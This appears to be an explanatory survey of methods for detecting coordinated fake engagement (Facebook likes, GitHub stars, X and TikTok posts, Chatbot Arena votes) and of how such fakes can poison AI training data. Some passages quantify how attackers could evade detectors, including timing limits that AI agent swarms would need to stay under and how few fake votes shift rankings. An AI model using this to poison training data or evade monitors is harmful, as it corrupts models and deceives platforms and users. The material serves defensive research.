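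A method based on friendships instead of timing would have missed many of these accounts. Cao and colleagues compared their results with SybilRank, which ranks accounts by how well their friendships connect them to legitimate users. Only about 15% of the accounts caught for page likes ranked at the bottom. Some of the others were quite well connected, as one would expect of accounts that attackers had taken over from real people.

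The number of accounts SynchroTrap caught each week for page likes fell after the first month and settled at around 100,000. The team suspected that SynchroTrap had deprived attackers of accounts or made them pause. Some attackers may have learned to avoid it, which would also lower the number caught.

The system compared accounts daily and grouped them about once a week, in a job that took around 15 hours. That was fast enough for correcting a page's like count, but would be too slow for a training cycle as short as Cursor's.

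### What it costs to avoid detection

A seller can avoid acting in lockstep by spreading likes over more time or by using each account for fewer customers. Both are expensive, because buyers often want a certain number of likes by a deadline, and using each account less means obtaining more accounts.

Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect on sellers with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not the limits Facebook used. Once a seller's accounts had a few pages in common, the group could add only about three likes a day to each further page without being caught, so an order for 1,000 likes would take nearly a year. That limit would be too strict for an individual user but is reasonable for a group that keeps acting together.

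Neither team could prove that a cleverer seller would face a useful limit. For CopyCatch, the question is a version of the Zarankiewicz problem, which has remained unsolved in general since 1951. With realistic thresholds, the best general formula gives a maximum larger than the total number of possible likes. Cao and colleagues derive a ceiling on the number of accounts that can act on one object without detection. With their example settings of one-hour windows and a one-week detection period, the ceiling is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, far more than anyone could own.

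The protection therefore comes mainly from the economics of selling likes. Someone who wants to influence a training dataset may have no customer waiting and only one item to promote, so it would be easier for them to be patient. This is more worrying because few bad ratings were needed in *LLM Hypnosis*, although those were ratings of a chatbot's answers, not page likes.

### Later systems and current figures

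Later systems still relied on the idea that fake accounts resemble each other too closely, but used different evidence. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks*, looked for synchronised behaviour using only the pattern of connections. *HoloScope* (2017) used timing again, combining graph structure with sudden spikes in activity. On data from the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo, it balanced precision and recall better than the methods it was compared with.

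*Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, introduces FRAUDAR, a method designed to detect fake accounts that hide among genuine activity. In a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links, it found a dense group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. Researchers have also applied CopyCatch to public records of GitHub stars, and recent studies of X and TikTok have tested different time windows.

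Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported acting against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. According to Social Media Today, its estimate for the first quarter was 3%, but that was a share of monthly users, so the figures do not establish that the problem grew.

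The number of accounts removed is a poor guide to how many remain. It rises both when attackers create more accounts and when detection improves, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that the company detects millions of accounts within minutes of their creation. Facebook (2019) considered the most important measure to be the share of accounts that are fake. At the time, it found over 99% of the accounts it removed before any user reported them, but this percentage leaves out fake accounts that nobody found. Facebook also warned that a sociable newcomer who sends many friend requests can look like a spammer.

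None of these figures measures the share of likes that are fake. If 5% of accounts were fake and each gave three times as many likes as a genuine account, they would supply about 14% of all likes. Hijacked accounts would add more fake likes, but estimates of fake accounts don't include them. They were behind most of the groups that Facebook colleagues of Beutel et al. investigated in 2013.

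## Repository stars on GitHub

GitHub hosts software projects, called repositories, and lets users star the ones they like. A star resembles a like on a Facebook page, since it records only an account, a repository and a time. Facebook keeps its records of likes private, but anyone can download a history of GitHub stars and test a detector on it. AI developers have also used star counts to choose the code that their models learn from.

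Even a genuine star is weak evidence of code quality. According to *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), which reports an experiment that added stars to repositories, some people use stars as bookmarks and others use them to signal approval to their followers. GitHub also uses stars to recommend projects, so a star can bring a repository more attention.

### Choosing code by its stars

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether popular repositories make better training data. They belonged to BigCode, an open research project that had collected freely licensed code from GitHub. Earlier developers had assumed that popularity was a sign of quality. The paper cites the Pile, a large text collection from 2020, and a 2022 study of code models as work that selected code by its stars.

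The team trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript. It then trained the same kind of model only on files from repositories with at least five stars, which left about 83 GB. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars.

The team tested both models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was expected to pass hidden tests. It also removed single lines from working programs and checked how often each model restored them exactly.

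| Test | Training data | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | All files | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| HumanEval | Five or more stars | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| MBPP | All files | 54% | 64% | 67% |
| MBPP | Five or more stars | 49% | 59% | 63% |
| Missing line | All files | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| Missing line | Five or more stars | 54% | 57% | 37% |

The star filter made results on the programming problems worse in every comparison. Three other filters, including one that removed near-duplicate files, had small and mostly neutral or positive effects on those problems. The star-filtered model was slightly better at writing descriptions of Python functions, but the team attributes differences on that task to the share of Python in the training data.

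Losing so much data could itself have hurt the star-filtered model. Both models trained on the same total amount of text, so the star-filtered one trained on each file about three times as often. Ben Allal and colleagues argue that the loss of data doesn't fully explain the result, because the star-filtered model fell behind early in training. They did not train a model on a random 83 GB of the same code, which would have separated the effect of having less data from the effect of selecting files by stars.

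Fake stars probably didn't affect the result much, since they were rare when BigCode collected its data. Genuine stars seem to have been a poor guide to useful training code, possibly because people star a whole project, often for what it does, while a model learns from individual files.

It is unclear how many AI developers still select code by stars, and many companies do not publish how they select their data. *StarCoder* (2023), a report on a later BigCode model, describes cleaning the data with simple rules and manual inspection. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), researchers had a language model rate about 222,000 code files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, then used the ratings to train a quality filter. Such a filter scores the code itself, but developers can still use stars at other stages, such as choosing which repositories to download.

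### How StarScout finds suspicious stars

Sellers offer GitHub stars openly. A web search in July 2024 found prices from about $0.10 to $2 per star, with delivery times from a few minutes to a month. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces StarScout, a detector built to measure how common purchased stars are.

StarScout reads GHArchive, a public record of events on GitHub that covers about 60 million users and 310 million repositories. The team searched the part from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars. GHArchive does not keep a repository's code, but it keeps the record of a star after the account or repository is gone, so StarScout can find campaigns that GitHub has already shut down.

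StarScout then works in three steps:

1. **Low activity.** It finds accounts that have starred one repository and done almost nothing else. They may have at most one other recorded event, such as making a copy of the repository, and it must concern the same repository on the same day. StarScout ignores repositories with fewer than 50 of these stars, because sellers often have a minimum order of about that size.
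2. **Lockstep.** It looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which each repository received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. As in Facebook's CopyCatch, whose search method StarScout adapts, each repository has its own time window. StarScout searches six months of data at a time, in overlapping blocks.
3. **Post-processing.** It keeps a repository only if suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars.

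The third step is needed because fake accounts may also star well-known projects to look normal. In the first version of the study, StarScout flagged 1,143 of the roughly 97,000 stars on Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. The flagged stars were scattered over several years and made almost no difference to the editor's popularity, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that Microsoft bought them.

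### From 4.5 million to six million

StarScout flagged about six million stars on 26,254 repositories. Of these, 4.93 million came from the lockstep search and 1.06 million from the low-activity search. Post-processing left 3.81 million stars, given by about 301,000 accounts to 18,617 repositories. The six million in the paper's title therefore includes more than two million stars that the team did not consider good enough evidence of a campaign.

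The first version, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used data up to October 2024. The figure in its title is the count before post-processing, which reduced the total from 4.53 million stars to 3.1 million. One version describes the time window as 15 days on either side of a central date and the other as a 30-day interval, which is the same length.

Most of the increase came from the lockstep search, which found 1.35 million more stars. Some of those were probably from months the first version had already covered, because the new block of data overlapped with the old one. For example, the number of repositories with suspected campaigns in July 2024 rose from 3,216 to 3,499.

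In most months before 2022, StarScout found at most ten repositories with fake-star campaigns, but by 2024 it was finding thousands. The 3,499 it found in July 2024 were 16.7% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. Suspected fakes were still only about 1% of all stars, but they were concentrated on repositories with few genuine ones. They can therefore distort a star filter despite their small share, because the filter counts all repositories above a threshold equally.

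About 90% of the repositories with fake star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. Their names often advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were meant to spread malware. One that they examined before its removal had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. It was presented as a blockchain application, but a command hidden far to the right on one line of its code started a program that stole cryptocurrency.

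The team also read the descriptions of several hundred repositories that were still online. Spam and phishing made up 22.6% of them, and AI projects, including code for academic papers and start-ups' products, made up 16.6%. Others were blockchain projects, tools and tutorials. A code dataset is more likely to include projects like these than a short-lived malware page. More than 80% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days, so a dataset developer would have had to copy their code quickly to include it.

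### Deletion as a test of the detector

The team had no list of stars known to be fake, and buying some for a test repository would have paid the sellers and added to the spam on GitHub. Instead, it checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had since disappeared, assuming that GitHub removes many of those involved in fraud. For comparison, it randomly sampled 10,000 repositories with at least 50 stars and 10,000 users who had starred them.

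| Share no longer on GitHub | Before post-processing | After post-processing | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories, low activity | 14.4% | 79.4% | |
| Repositories, lockstep | 82.0% | 90.7% | |
| All flagged repositories | 70.1% | 90.4% | 5.0% |
| Accounts, low activity | 19.2% | 72.3% | |
| Accounts, lockstep | 23.0% | 48.8% | |
| All flagged accounts | 18.8% | 57.1% | 3.5% |

The difference from the random samples is large, but a deletion rate is not the same as precision. A rough estimate is possible if genuine accounts that StarScout flagged by mistake disappear at the same rate as random ones. Even if every fake account had disappeared, the share of flagged accounts that were fake would have to be at least

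(0.571 − 0.035) / (1 − 0.035) = 0.56

or 56%. The true share would be higher if GitHub had missed some of the fakes, as it probably had. The same calculation gives at least 90% for repositories after post-processing, but only 16% for accounts before it. Deletion therefore provides good support for the list of repositories, moderate support for the shorter list of accounts and very little for the six million stars as a whole.

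The estimate for repositories may still be too high. GitHub can remove a repository for spreading malware or pirated software whether or not its stars are fake, and random repositories are much less likely to contain either. A fairer comparison would use repositories that offered game cheats or cracked software but had no suspicious stars. GitHub may also look for some of the same patterns as StarScout, so both could make the same mistakes.

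Lost stars are more direct evidence. The median star count of flagged repositories that were still online fell from 171 in the first version to 96 by October 2024. A fall of that size suggests that GitHub had removed many of the accounts behind the stars, though some users may have withdrawn theirs.

Post-processing probably also dropped some repositories that had fake stars but fell short of the thresholds. Judging from the figures, about 20% of the 7,637 repositories it dropped had disappeared, four times the rate in the random sample.

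The team estimated recall using a list of 847 repositories and 15,672 accounts linked to the Stargazer Ghost Network, a malware operation that other researchers had exposed. StarScout found 81.2% of the repositories and 76.0% of the accounts. All of the repositories had more than 50 stars and belonged to one large operation, the kind of activity StarScout was designed to find. Its recall for smaller or more careful buyers is unknown.

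The title includes the word "suspected" because public data cannot establish whether a particular star is fake. Outside researchers lack evidence that GitHub has, such as users' IP addresses. He and colleagues note that even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories, it would still wrongly flag about 180 of them. They consider its results insufficient grounds for punishing anyone and avoid naming repositories that are not obviously malicious. Other researchers have nevertheless begun to rely on StarScout. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a study of several kinds of abuse on GitHub, uses it to detect fake stars.

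### Genuine users and missed fakes

The low-activity search can easily catch beginners. Suppose a teacher asks 60 students to open GitHub accounts and star the course repository, and none of them uses GitHub again. All 60 accounts would match the low-activity pattern. If the repository had few other stars, it would also pass post-processing and look like the target of a campaign.

Genuine users can also match the lockstep pattern, because 30 days is a long window. Facebook's detectors could treat likes within a few hours of each other as suspicious, but many people who follow the same newsletter will star the same new projects within a month. Requiring ten shared repositories does more to rule out coincidence than the timing does. Post-processing should protect popular projects, whose other stars will outnumber the flagged ones, but a small project could still be wrongly flagged.

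An account's other activity does not always show whether it is real. About 78% of the accounts in suspected campaigns did almost nothing except star repositories. Another 15%, or roughly 44,000 accounts, also created repositories and uploaded code. In a sample of these, some appeared to be uploading artificial projects as cover, but the team could not tell whether others were real.

An empty profile is even weaker evidence. In the first version, 80.7% of accounts in suspected campaigns listed no website, but so did 79.3% of ordinary users. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of software for building AI agents, flags any star with at least two of three warning signs: an empty profile, an account no more than seven days old, and a star given during an hour of unusually heavy starring. It therefore flags every star from a new account with an empty profile. For Langflow, one of the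 three projects with the highest share of flagged stars, most of the flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. The busiest hour brought only 117 stars, and the study suggests that real public interest may have grown at the same time as the unusual activity.

StarScout also misses some fake stars by design. Developers in exchange groups star each other's projects from their normal accounts, and the database project OceanBase once offered gifts for stars. An established user who stars one project for a gift matches neither of StarScout's patterns. Hao He and colleagues would still count that star as fake, because it inflates the total without showing that the user values, uses or wants to bookmark the project.

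Small purchases are a greater concern for training data. One seller offered orders of 20 stars at $0.12 each, so for $2.40 anyone could have raised a repository well above the five-star threshold in the SantaCoder experiment. StarScout would not report a campaign that small.

### Removing flagged stars from a code dataset

In an invented example, a developer collects code from repositories with at least 100 stars, and a small library for reading weather data has 130. It received 70 of them in one month, and StarScout flagged 58 of those. The library meets the conditions for a suspected campaign, since the 58 stars are 83% of that month's total and 45% of the overall total. Subtracting the flagged stars leaves 72, which is below the minimum of 100, so the developer drops all of the library's files.

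That decision is correct only if fewer than 28 of the 58 flagged stars were genuine. If 56% of them were fake (the minimum estimated above for accounts after post-processing), about 32 were fake and 26 were genuine. The library would then have 98 genuine stars. If two more of the flagged stars were genuine, it would have met the cut-off.

With a cut-off of five stars, the developer would keep the library either way. VS Code would also stay in the dataset, since it would still have about 96,000 stars after losing 1,143. Removing flagged stars therefore mainly affects which repositories close to the cut-off are selected, and a few detector errors can decide whether one of these is kept.

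The fake stars may also have attracted some of the 72 remaining stars. He et al. found that a 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the following month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more genuine stars. After two months the association turned negative. These are correlations, and owners who buy stars may also neglect their projects. But subtracting the fake stars would not undo any early boost they gave.

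## Coordinated posting and sharing on X and TikTok

The models that select what people see on X and TikTok learn from engagement. Fake engagement can therefore change what the models promote, even to people who never see the accounts behind it.

### What X's ranking model learns

In the documentation for its For You feed, X (2026) describes a model that looks at a user's past likes, replies and shares and predicts what the user will do with each new post. It estimates the probabilities of 15 actions. Eleven of them, such as liking, reposting or lingering on a post, suggest interest. The other four suggest dislike: marking a post as not interesting, reporting it, and muting or blocking its author. The feed ranks posts mainly by

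score = sum of (weight × probability) over all the actions

Actions that suggest dislike have negative weights. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a repost 2 and a report −20. A post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.05. If training on fake reposts raises the model's predicted chance of a repost to 3%, the score rises to 0.09. Fake reports that raise the predicted chance of a report to 0.3% would instead cut the score to 0.01, so coordinated accounts could suppress a post as well as promote it.

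X says it has eliminated all hand-engineered features, which leaves the model heavily dependent on engagement history. X's documentation describes filters that keep spam posts out of the feed but no step that removes fake likes from the training data. Hiding a spam post would not undo what the model had already learned from the post's likes.

The model tailors its predictions to each user, so it may learn from a crude bot mainly how other crude bots behave. Accounts that first build a normal-looking history could have more influence on what real people see.

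TikTok's feed also relies on viewing time, likes and shares. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* that the feed depends little on who follows whom, so a video from an unknown account can reach a large audience if it gets the right reactions.

Coordinated accounts also tend to act early. Cinelli and colleagues studied tweets about the 2019 UK election and found that coordinated accounts retweeted sooner than other accounts and drew slightly more users into sharing a post. The team defined coordination by similarity alone, so some of these accounts probably belonged to sincere campaigners.

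### Building a similarity network

Most researchers look for coordinated accounts in roughly the same way:

1. They choose a behaviour, such as sharing the same link, using the same hashtags, reposting the same post or posting at the same time.
2. They list what each account did and measure how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. They link similar accounts in a network and remove the weak links.
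4. They look for account clusters, often called communities.
5. They inspect the communities for signs of common control.

Facebook's SynchroTrap measured similarity with the Jaccard formula, which counts every match equally. Luceri's and Cinelli's teams instead used cosine similarity and gave rare items more weight. They represented each account as a list of numbers, one for each hashtag it used, with larger numbers for rarer hashtags.

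Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 accounts. A hashtag that 5,000 of them used has a weight of ln(10,000/5,000), or 0.69, and one that only ten used has a weight of ln(10,000/10), or 6.91. Suppose also that two accounts have each used one popular and one rare hashtag. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity is 0.01 if they share only the popular hashtag and 0.99 if they share only the rare one.

Researchers often find communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups of accounts that are more strongly linked to each other than they would be if links had formed at random. The algorithm divides almost any network into groups, even a random one, so it is very important to inspect the groups at the end.

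### Election videos on TikTok

Luceri and colleagues applied this approach to roughly 793,000 TikTok videos about the US presidential election, posted by 238,000 accounts in August and September 2024. They built a separate network for each behaviour and kept the most central accounts, meaning those with strong links to many other well-connected accounts. For hashtags and web links, they kept the top 2% of accounts. For posting times, they used a stricter filter, keeping only the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts and then the top 5% of the remaining accounts.

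| Behaviour | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Same hashtags in the same order | 68 accounts in August and 68 in September that posted duplicated political videos |
| Links to the same website in video descriptions | 16 accounts in August and 33 in September that promoted a film about a candidate |
| Posting similar videos within minutes | Groups promoting candidates, merchandise, stock-market videos and appeals for donations |
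| Video replies to comments | Partisan users who seemed to act independently |
| Reusing other users' videos through TikTok's Duet and Stitch tools | No suspicious groups |
| Similar comments | People reacting to the same news |
| Similar speech in videos | People reusing the same clips |

The clearest case was the group of 68 accounts in August. Their usernames all began with the same candidate's name, and their videos had the same watermark. One sequence of five hashtags appeared in 624 video descriptions. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and more than a third of their videos had AI-generated voices.

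The team had no list of known coordinated accounts, so it could not measure precision or recall. Its top-2% rule would also have flagged some accounts in any dataset. The evidence that the August group was coordinated is convincing because the names, watermarks and posting times all supported it, and the hashtag search had not used any of them.

The team studied coordinated posting rather than fake likes. It could not examine reposts properly because its data contained few of them and TikTok gives researchers limited access. The amount of fake engagement these accounts gave or received is therefore unknown. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts.

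### Combining behaviours over time

A campaign that is obvious from its hashtags may leave no trace in its web links. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, therefore examined reposts, hashtags, mentions and links together. They also replaced the fixed time window with a weight that fades gradually. Each time two accounts share the same item, the link between them gains

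e^(−β × gap) / (n − 1)

Here gap is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that shared the item, and β sets how quickly the weight fades. Suppose the weight halves every ten minutes. If two accounts share a web page ten minutes apart and only one other account shares it, their link gains 0.5/2, or 0.25. If they share a page within seconds of each other but 999 other accounts share it, their link gains only about 0.001.

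The team built one layer of the network for each type of action, gave each layer its own β, and searched for communities across all the layers. They tested the method on data from 26 information operations (covert campaigns to influence public opinion) in which researchers already knew which accounts had taken part.

The combined method ranked best of 20 on weighted precision, a measure the team devised that gives higher scores to large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts. Its average rank across the 26 operations was 3.12, just ahead of 3.38 for a method that looks for accounts mentioning the same users at the same time. When the team averaged the ranks over six measures, the combined method came second. The groups it found tended to include few accounts from outside the campaign, but it could split one campaign into several groups.

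Matching hashtag sequences, which exposed the clearest groups on TikTok, ranked 18th of the 20 methods by weighted precision, and counting shared retweets ranked last. A method that works well for one campaign can easily fail for another.

A fading weight still requires choosing a timescale, through the parameter β. The team chose the value of β that gave the highest modularity, a score for how sharply a network divides into communities. In a later paper, three of the same researchers warn that even random networks can have high modularity.

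### How the time window changes the result

Fixed windows are still common, and Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested how much their length matters in *Setting the clock*. For 14 information operations, they linked accounts that reposted the same post within the same window. They tried seven window lengths, from ten seconds to one day, and compared the resulting communities with the known campaign accounts.

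Longer time windows revealed many more communities. In the Qatar dataset, the average number rose from 1.6 with ten-second windows to 526 with one-day windows. The communities generally did not become much larger as a share of all accounts, so longer windows mostly added communities instead of merging them.

Precision generally fell as the windows grew, because ordinary users who had reposted the same content were grouped with the campaign accounts. A detector with a short window, such as ten seconds, would have worked well on some campaigns but missed others almost completely. In the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria datasets, communities made up mostly of campaign accounts appeared in more than 80% of even the shorter windows, but in the Armenian dataset and one of the Venezuelan ones, they almost never appeared.

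These precision figures are probably higher than the method would achieve in practice, because the team calculated them only for windows with at least one community made up mostly of campaign accounts. Someone searching without labels would also have to examine the windows that contained only innocent groups.

Overlapping the windows to catch actions on either side of a boundary made little difference, perhaps because a group that often acts together will usually do so within the same window at some point. The team had also merged each window with the next before searching for communities, which may have solved much of the problem.

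Requiring repeated matches can also hide a campaign. With one-minute windows, the largest community in the Egypt–UAE data consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts for most of the period. But any two of its members rarely had more than one repost in common within a minute, so a rule requiring two matches per window would have removed most of the links between them.

Someone cleaning a training dataset will not know the timing of a campaign's posts and shares in advance, so they may have to try several time windows. Each extra window increases the chance that a group of accounts will look suspicious by coincidence.

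### When timing is too weak to reveal a group

A similarity network shows which accounts are most alike, but not whether they are more alike than independent people would be. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) test this in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* and work out when a search is likely to fail.

They start with pairs of accounts that acted on the same item, such as a post or hashtag. For each item, they measure the average gap between the two accounts' actions. They then randomise the times 100 times according to a null model and count how often the gap is at least as short by chance. The result is a p-value, which is small when chance rarely produces such close timing. After combining the p-values for all the items a pair shares, they calculate

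score = −ln(p) − 1

Independent accounts should have an average score of 0. A pair with a p-value of 0.01 has a score of 3.6.

The chance of finding a group depends on its size k, the total number of accounts n and the average score μ of the pairs inside the group. For small groups, the paper's main result is that no test is reliable if

μ < √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

Below this limit, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing a real group add up to at least 34%, however much computing power the analyst has. Fast tests work for small groups if

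μ > √n / (k − 1)

For groups larger than about √(2n), the second limit is lower, at roughly √2 × n/k². These formulas are approximations for large datasets. With 10,000 accounts, they give the following limits:

| Accounts in the group | No reliable test below | Fast tests work above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Between the two limits, the fast tests fail and checking every possible group would take far too long. A group of 200 can therefore stand out even if its timing is fairly loose, while a group of 20 has to be very closely synchronised.

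The calculation assumes that the coordinated accounts form a single group, that all its members are equally synchronised and that the analyst knows its size. It also treats every pair as independent evidence, although pairs that share an account are related, and assumes that the two accounts in every pair have acted on at least one common item. Most pairs have not, and the team gives them a score of 0, which makes the limits less exact.

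The null model must also describe ordinary behaviour correctly. The team tried four null models on the 26 operations from the 2025 study, treating each type of action in each operation as a separate case.

| What the null model treats as ordinary timing | Cases where fast tests should work |
|---|---|
| Any time in the whole period | 84% |
| Any time while the account was active | 81% |
| The account's usual hours on that day of the week | 54% |
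| Any time when accounts acted on the same item | 36% |

The same accounts can thus look easy or hard to find, depending on what the analyst attributes to chance. Averaged over all cases, μ for the campaign accounts was 3.43 with the first null model and 0.73 with the third. For a group of 50 among 10,000 accounts, 3.43 would be well above the limit for fast tests and 0.73 well below it.

The simpler null models are not necessarily better, because they also gave positive scores to ordinary accounts. People who are awake at the same hours or react to the same news often act at nearly the same time. The strictest model found no signal in half the cases, because many items in the data had only two users, which left no wider pattern of activity to compare those users' behavior with.

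To test the theory in practice, the team tried to recover the campaign accounts. It measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect result. For reposts, its best median F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best method in the earlier study. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team gave its method the number of campaign accounts to find, while the earlier study scored whichever community best matched the campaign. The median F1 was at most 0.04 in cases classed as hard or impossible under the theory.

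The method also found tightly linked groups almost everywhere, whether or not they were the campaign. With the second null model, ten cases were impossible according to the theory. In all ten, the network had a significantly stronger cluster than random shuffling produced, but the accounts the method picked out matched the campaign no better than a random selection. A dense cluster is therefore poor evidence of an information operation, and a training team that deleted every such cluster could remove a lot of honest engagement.

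In theory, combining M equally informative and independent types of action lowers both limits by a factor of √M, so four types would halve them. In practice, a typical pair of accounts had only one or two of the seven types in common, and different parts of a campaign used different types. Combining the types did not by itself make any operation easy to detect.

The simplest null models recovered the campaigns best, but the team suspects that this is partly because of how other researchers built the datasets. Those researchers chose the comparison accounts by hashtag and date and included at most 100 posts from each, which may have made the timing of their posts look different from that of the campaigns. The labels may also leave out operations that the platform missed. Both problems would make detection look easier than it is.

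### Fans, activists and newsrooms

A training team could detect coordination perfectly and still not know which engagement to remove, because legitimate accounts also coordinate. Fans arrange to share a new song, activists post the same hashtag before a vote, and a broadcaster's local stations publish a story at the same minute. Cinelli and colleagues report that researchers have had good results detecting coordination but only limited success separating authentic coordination from inauthentic. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating any exceptional level of coordination as malicious.

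Comparisons with ordinary users can prevent some mistakes. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä cite a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues that re-examined earlier suggestions that different states had coordinated their information operations with each other. The statistical evidence for this disappeared once Pantè's team included ordinary accounts.

Besides the similarity itself, researchers can look at how the accounts began, what they did before and what they post. Luceri and colleagues found accounts that had exchanged usernames and others that appealed for donations to different families through the same PayPal links. In one group of 68 accounts, 21 had names consisting of "user" and a long number. Such a name is weak evidence, because someone who never chose a username may also have one, but identical videos and empty profiles strengthened the case.

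The same checks cleared the partisan users who posted video replies. These users shared a political side and some hashtags, but not posting times, profile pictures or scripts. The team concluded that they were simply people with strong views. It also warned that others could use such detection to suppress dissent or mislabel genuine activism.

Some cases remain unclear even with this evidence. A group whose videos say "Team" and a candidate's name is open about its loyalty, and volunteers could be running its accounts. For training, it may matter more whether each person judged each video. If 1,000 supporters repost everything a campaign sends them, the reposts are evidence that they support the candidate, but poor evidence that any particular video is good.

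Mistaken bot suspensions can also remove honest engagement from people's secondary accounts. On 9 April 2026, X's head of product said it was suspending 208 bots a minute, which would be about 300,000 a day. Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, citing WIRED, reports that X also suspended people's secondary accounts, including some they used to like and repost adult content privately. A ranking model that lost those accounts would learn less about interests that people prefer to keep separate from their names.

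### Judging one account at a time

Unlike similarity networks, bot classifiers assess each account separately, using features such as how often it posts, when it was created, how many followers it has and what kind of language it uses. They can therefore flag a lone spammer, but they can miss accounts that look normal individually, including those of people who coordinate without software.

Language models have made it harder to tell whether an individual account is automated. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a network of 1,140 accounts on Twitter (now X). The accounts promoted websites and appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. Some were identifiable because they posted ChatGPT's refusals, which included the phrase "as an AI language model".

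Botometer, a classifier that scores individual accounts, could not reliably distinguish the fox8 accounts from people. Detectors for AI-written text also failed. But the accounts replied to and reposted one another so much that they formed a dense cluster, which made them easier to detect by their connections than by their writing. The 1,140 coordinated bots in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* are probably the same accounts, since the number matches.

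In August 2026, X claimed to have found a network of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected were Chinese. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, 200 of them had posted text, images and comic strips about the effect of AI data centres on electricity prices and local power grids. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, calls the announcement X's first public takedown in years.

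TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) both attribute the figure of 200,000 accounts to X, so neither independently confirms it. Press coverage focused on the 200 accounts that posted about AI, only 0.1% of the network. If the other accounts were liking and reposting, they could have had a much greater effect on X's ranking model.

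AI agents could make such networks harder to find. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of agents could maintain consistent personas, adapt to people's responses and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. The article does not report how often existing detectors would catch such groups.

The timing limits suggest that an operator with 200 agents among 10,000 accounts would have to reduce their average score below about 0.35 to escape the fast tests and below 0.20 to escape any reliable test. Random delays might be enough. But the agents would still have to promote the same posts, and the timing test ignores which posts accounts choose. A shared preference for obscure posts could expose agents that never act at the same time, though real fans of an obscure singer would also share such a preference.

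## Votes on Chatbot Arena

Likes and shares mostly show who acted, on what and when. A vote on Chatbot Arena also records a choice between two answers, so a detector can compare each voter's choices with other people's choices between the same models.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor picks one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into one score per language model. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The total passed two million that October.

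### Votes as training data

Chatbot Arena's operators publish some of the votes, and others train models on them. Chiang and colleagues planned to release more than 100,000 votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used a release of 55,000 votes, each with the two answers being compared. They note that such open platforms have helped researchers train and test reward models. LMArena's policy (2025) still described releasing a fraction of its data.

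A larger public log holds about 1.8 million votes but no prompts or answers. Researchers can't train a reward model on it without that text, but they can use it to study voters and test detectors.

A fake vote can distort the ranking. If the operators release the vote with the conversation text, it can also distort any reward model trained on that data. The operators cannot delete the vote from copies that other people have already downloaded.

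### How many bad votes change the ranking

Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced some of the 55,000 votes with random ones and tracked the rankings of three models. When 10% of the votes were random, the first model rose from 39th to 34th place, the second fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. The changes were larger when 10% of the votes came from a simulated attacker who favoured one of the models. The first model rose from 39th to 28th when it was the one favoured, the second from 36th to 29th, and the third from 21st to 17th. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their rankings probably changed more easily than those of models with many votes would have.

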